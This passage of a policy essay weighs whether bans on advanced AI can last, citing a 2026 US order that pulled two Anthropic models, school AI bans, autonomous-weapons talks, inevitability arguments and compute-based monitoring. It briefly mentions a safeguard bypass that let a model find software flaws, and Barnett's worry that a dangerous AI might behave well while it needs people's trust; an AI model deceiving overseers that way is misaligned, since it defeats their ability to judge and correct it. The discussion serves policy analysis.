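The contract Google gave up in 2018 was small for the company. By 2025 military demand for AI was much larger, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a series of partnerships between arms makers and prominent AI companies. Military work also posed less risk to Google's reputation by then, because OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all agreed to work with the American military or its contractors.

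Both companies behaved as expected under premise 1, but a company's promise is about the weakest kind of ban. The managers who made it can withdraw it without anyone else's consent, and the only penalties are bad publicity and unhappy staff. A statute might have held despite the same temptation if several veto players had to agree to repeal it.

### The order that withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a very valuable AI system off the market in one evening. The Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any foreign national to have access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody,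 as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

Officials had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic obeyed the directive, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find, and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

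Two weeks later the department let some of the users with the most to gain, including organisations that defend critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day (Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then a customer with employees in Canada had sued the government.

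The models' value probably hastened their return, but the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had also added safeguards, so the government could say it had got what it wanted. The courts had no time to decide whether the order was lawful. Mayer Brown's lawyers call the order unprecedented and note that Congress was still considering a bill to give the department the power over remote access to software that the letter relied on.

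A single letter was enough to enforce the restriction because one company controlled the computers that ran the models. A letter would not have worked for a model that people had already downloaded. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. These measures restricted who could use finished models, but neither company had to stop developing better ones.

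### Schoolchildren and autonomous weapons

In January 2023 New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their devices and networks. They lifted the ban that May, when the head of the school system said the system had overlooked the technology's potential. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the city announced a new ban on generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools.

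AI became far more capable between the two bans, which made it more useful to children who want to avoid writing essays and more harmful to schools trying to teach them to write. The children have no vote on the rule, so their desire to use AI does not pressure the city to repeal it. But they can evade the rule at home, where the school system has no control.

Governments are also trying to restrict autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed in Geneva to start drafting international rules. Experts have two years to write the rules, and governments have not decided whether to make them binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

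An agreement to write rules is not a ban, and this one comes after the weapons have become useful. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so a drone that can finish an attack by itself has a big advantage. Dasdan cites the rapid growth of drone production on both sides as an example of competition overriding years of diplomacy.

Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which prohibited one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not another, the SS-25, that looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The only difference between a drone that waits for a human decision and one that doesn't may be its software, which an army can change after the inspectors leave. Autonomous weapons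 meet few of the conditions that most lists give for a lasting weapons ban.

### How AI differs from cloning

Advocates of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task, want something that none of these restrictions attempted. They want to stop companies from building better systems. In the 2023 debate about an AI pause, one participant asked Matthew Barnett how many human clones had ever been born, given that no police state had been needed to prevent them. Barnett accepted that a taboo might hold AI back for decades, but thought it improbable because AI differs from cloning in several ways:

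- Well-funded companies were already trying to build human-level AI, which Barnett doubted had ever been true of human cloning.
- AI would pay off sooner, and probably by much more.
- Cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars. Training a human-level AI would eventually cost only about $1 million, and people could then copy it, so one rich person would need to succeed only once.
- AI uses the same chips as video games and other products that nobody objects to.
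- Few people feel disgust at a piece of software.

The differences in funding and payoff are the most important, and both have grown since 2023. The point about shared equipment is weaker, because cloning a person would also use ordinary fertility clinic equipment. Disgust could change, and the other participant replied that people might come to feel it toward AI once AI controlled robots that could do their jobs, and that eugenics had been respectable until the Nazis adopted it.

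As for falling costs, the same participant argued that governments would at first need to control only very large collections of chips, and that by the time smaller collections were enough to build a dangerous system, governments would probably have stopped chips from improving. That might work, but it would require banning progress in computer hardware as well as one kind of AI.

Barnett also doubted that the world would ever agree that AI was dangerous, since a dangerous system might behave well while it needed people's trust. The other participant called this "a massive problem" and had no answer beyond hoping that it would not take a disaster to convince people.

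### Must somebody build it?

Barnett and colleagues argue in an essay for Mechanize that full automation is inevitable. They reason that a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refused advanced AI would fall far behind the rest. They don't think people can settle for AI that only assists workers, because a cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots that clean rooms by themselves.

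They also point out that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Similarly, they estimate that the computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. This is good evidence that if one inventor is stopped, another will make the same invention. But nobody had forbidden Bell or Gray to work on the telephone, so it is little help in predicting what happens when a rule binds every inventor at once.

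Drago answers by citing societies that left useful inventions unused. The Aztecs made wheeled toys but never built carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago rejects that explanation because people can push a wheelbarrow. Even if he is right, the Aztecs had no rivals with carts, whereas the companies and countries that build AI have many rivals.

His better example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power long before it could compete with coal, and so created a substitute for fossil fuels. Drago wants people to do the same with AI by building systems that make workers more productive, along with powerful tools for narrow purposes, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A better lawful alternative would reduce *V* in the violation condition, and so make a ban on more dangerous AI easier to keep.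 (Drago has a commercial interest in this view, as a co-founder of a company that builds AI meant to serve individual users.)

In AI, unlike in energy, money spent on a substitute may speed up development of the technology it was supposed to replace. Better solar panels do not improve coal plants, but an AI model that assists a programmer can, with further work, become one that replaces the programmer. Narrow tools like AlphaFold carry less of this risk.

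Drago also notes that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher more than a billion dollars. If progress depends on so few people, their decisions matter, and a company that really believed its goal was inevitable would not need to recruit them. AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objects, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, that the case for inevitability leaves out the possibility that humanity will become better at acting together. That is possible, but a ban adopted soon would have to rely on today's governments.

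### Giving up something valuable

In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the critics that governments restrict valuable technologies all the time, often unwisely. They argue that the FDA kills more people by delaying good drugs than it saves by blocking bad ones, and that regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. They think it would be absurd if a society that can give up so much for poor reasons could not give up a technology that would kill everyone.

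These examples show that governments sometimes sacrifice large benefits. But a country that approves drugs slowly can still buy them a few years later, and it does not lose a war or its main industries in the meantime. Governments fear that falling behind in AI would lead to both.

Aguirre tries to limit what people would give up under a ban. He would forbid only systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and would allow "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of these. Governments would enforce this by capping the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a system, which is feasible because few companies make the specialised chips. Aguirre expects Tool AI to provide most of what people want from AI, including medical progress.

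Aguirre describes companies' goal as capturing a large share of the world's roughly $100 trillion in annual economic output by replacing human workers. Tools that keep people in charge would earn them much less. Even 1% of that output would be worth $1 trillion a year, and individual companies could collect it.

Manheim, like Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that an unsafe system is not useful, so a ban on it gives up nothing. But nobody knows at what point AI becomes too dangerous to be useful, and companies approach that point in steps, each of which gives them a better product. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new generation of AI earns its maker $100 billion and carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. Each generation looks useful to the company that builds it, but after ten generations the total risk is almost 10%.

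### The precursors are already valuable

By Heninger's reasoning, superintelligence should be easier to ban than AI that people already use, because nobody has built it yet and no customer depends on it.

The precursors of superintelligence are among the most valuable products in the world. Companies are trying to reach superintelligence by improving the same models that they sell for writing software, doing research and answering questions. A ban that let them keep improving those models would not prevent much, so an effective ban would have to restrict the precursors too. It would therefore be expensive from its first day, and the companies opposing it would already be rich. A ban on human cloning, by contrast, could leave fertility clinics and animal breeders alone, because neither was likely to produce a human clone by accident.

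Yudkowsky and Soares would soften the effect of a freeze by letting people keep today's chatbots. "It's just that ChatGPT wouldn't change quite so often," they write. They are probably right that most users would hardly notice, and people resent losing something they have more than never getting something better. But investors would notice, because they have paid for chips and data centres in the expectation of much better models, and they could calculate how much a freeze had cost them.

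The ban would also become harder to enforce as computing got cheaper. Suppose that a dangerous system costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost halves every year. After five years it would cost about $31 million, and after ten about $1 million, the figure in Barnett's list. Regulators who had started by watching a few dozen organisations would then have to watch every business that could spend $1 million. To prevent this, they would also have to restrict research on chips and training methods, and more industries would then oppose the ban.

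Monitoring is most promising while training still takes enormous data centres, because inspectors can find buildings and count chips. Inspecting the AI itself is much harder. Fujimoto and Benz point out that researchers cannot yet examine a model's inner workings well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept, so AI has no equivalent of the neutron test. A limit on computing power is therefore easier to verify than a limit on what a system can do. Yudkowsky and Soares add that better verification would let governments safely permit more uses of AI chips under a ban. But on most of eight criteria, Dasdan rates AI as harder to control than the weapons in successful arms treaties, though these ratings are judgements, not measurements.

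*Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, would not require a treaty. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. That threat would reduce the gain from racing ahead, which a treaty cannot do if the only penalty for breaking it is that it collapses. But the threat works only against projects that rivals can find and reach, so it too would weaken as the necessary data centres became smaller.
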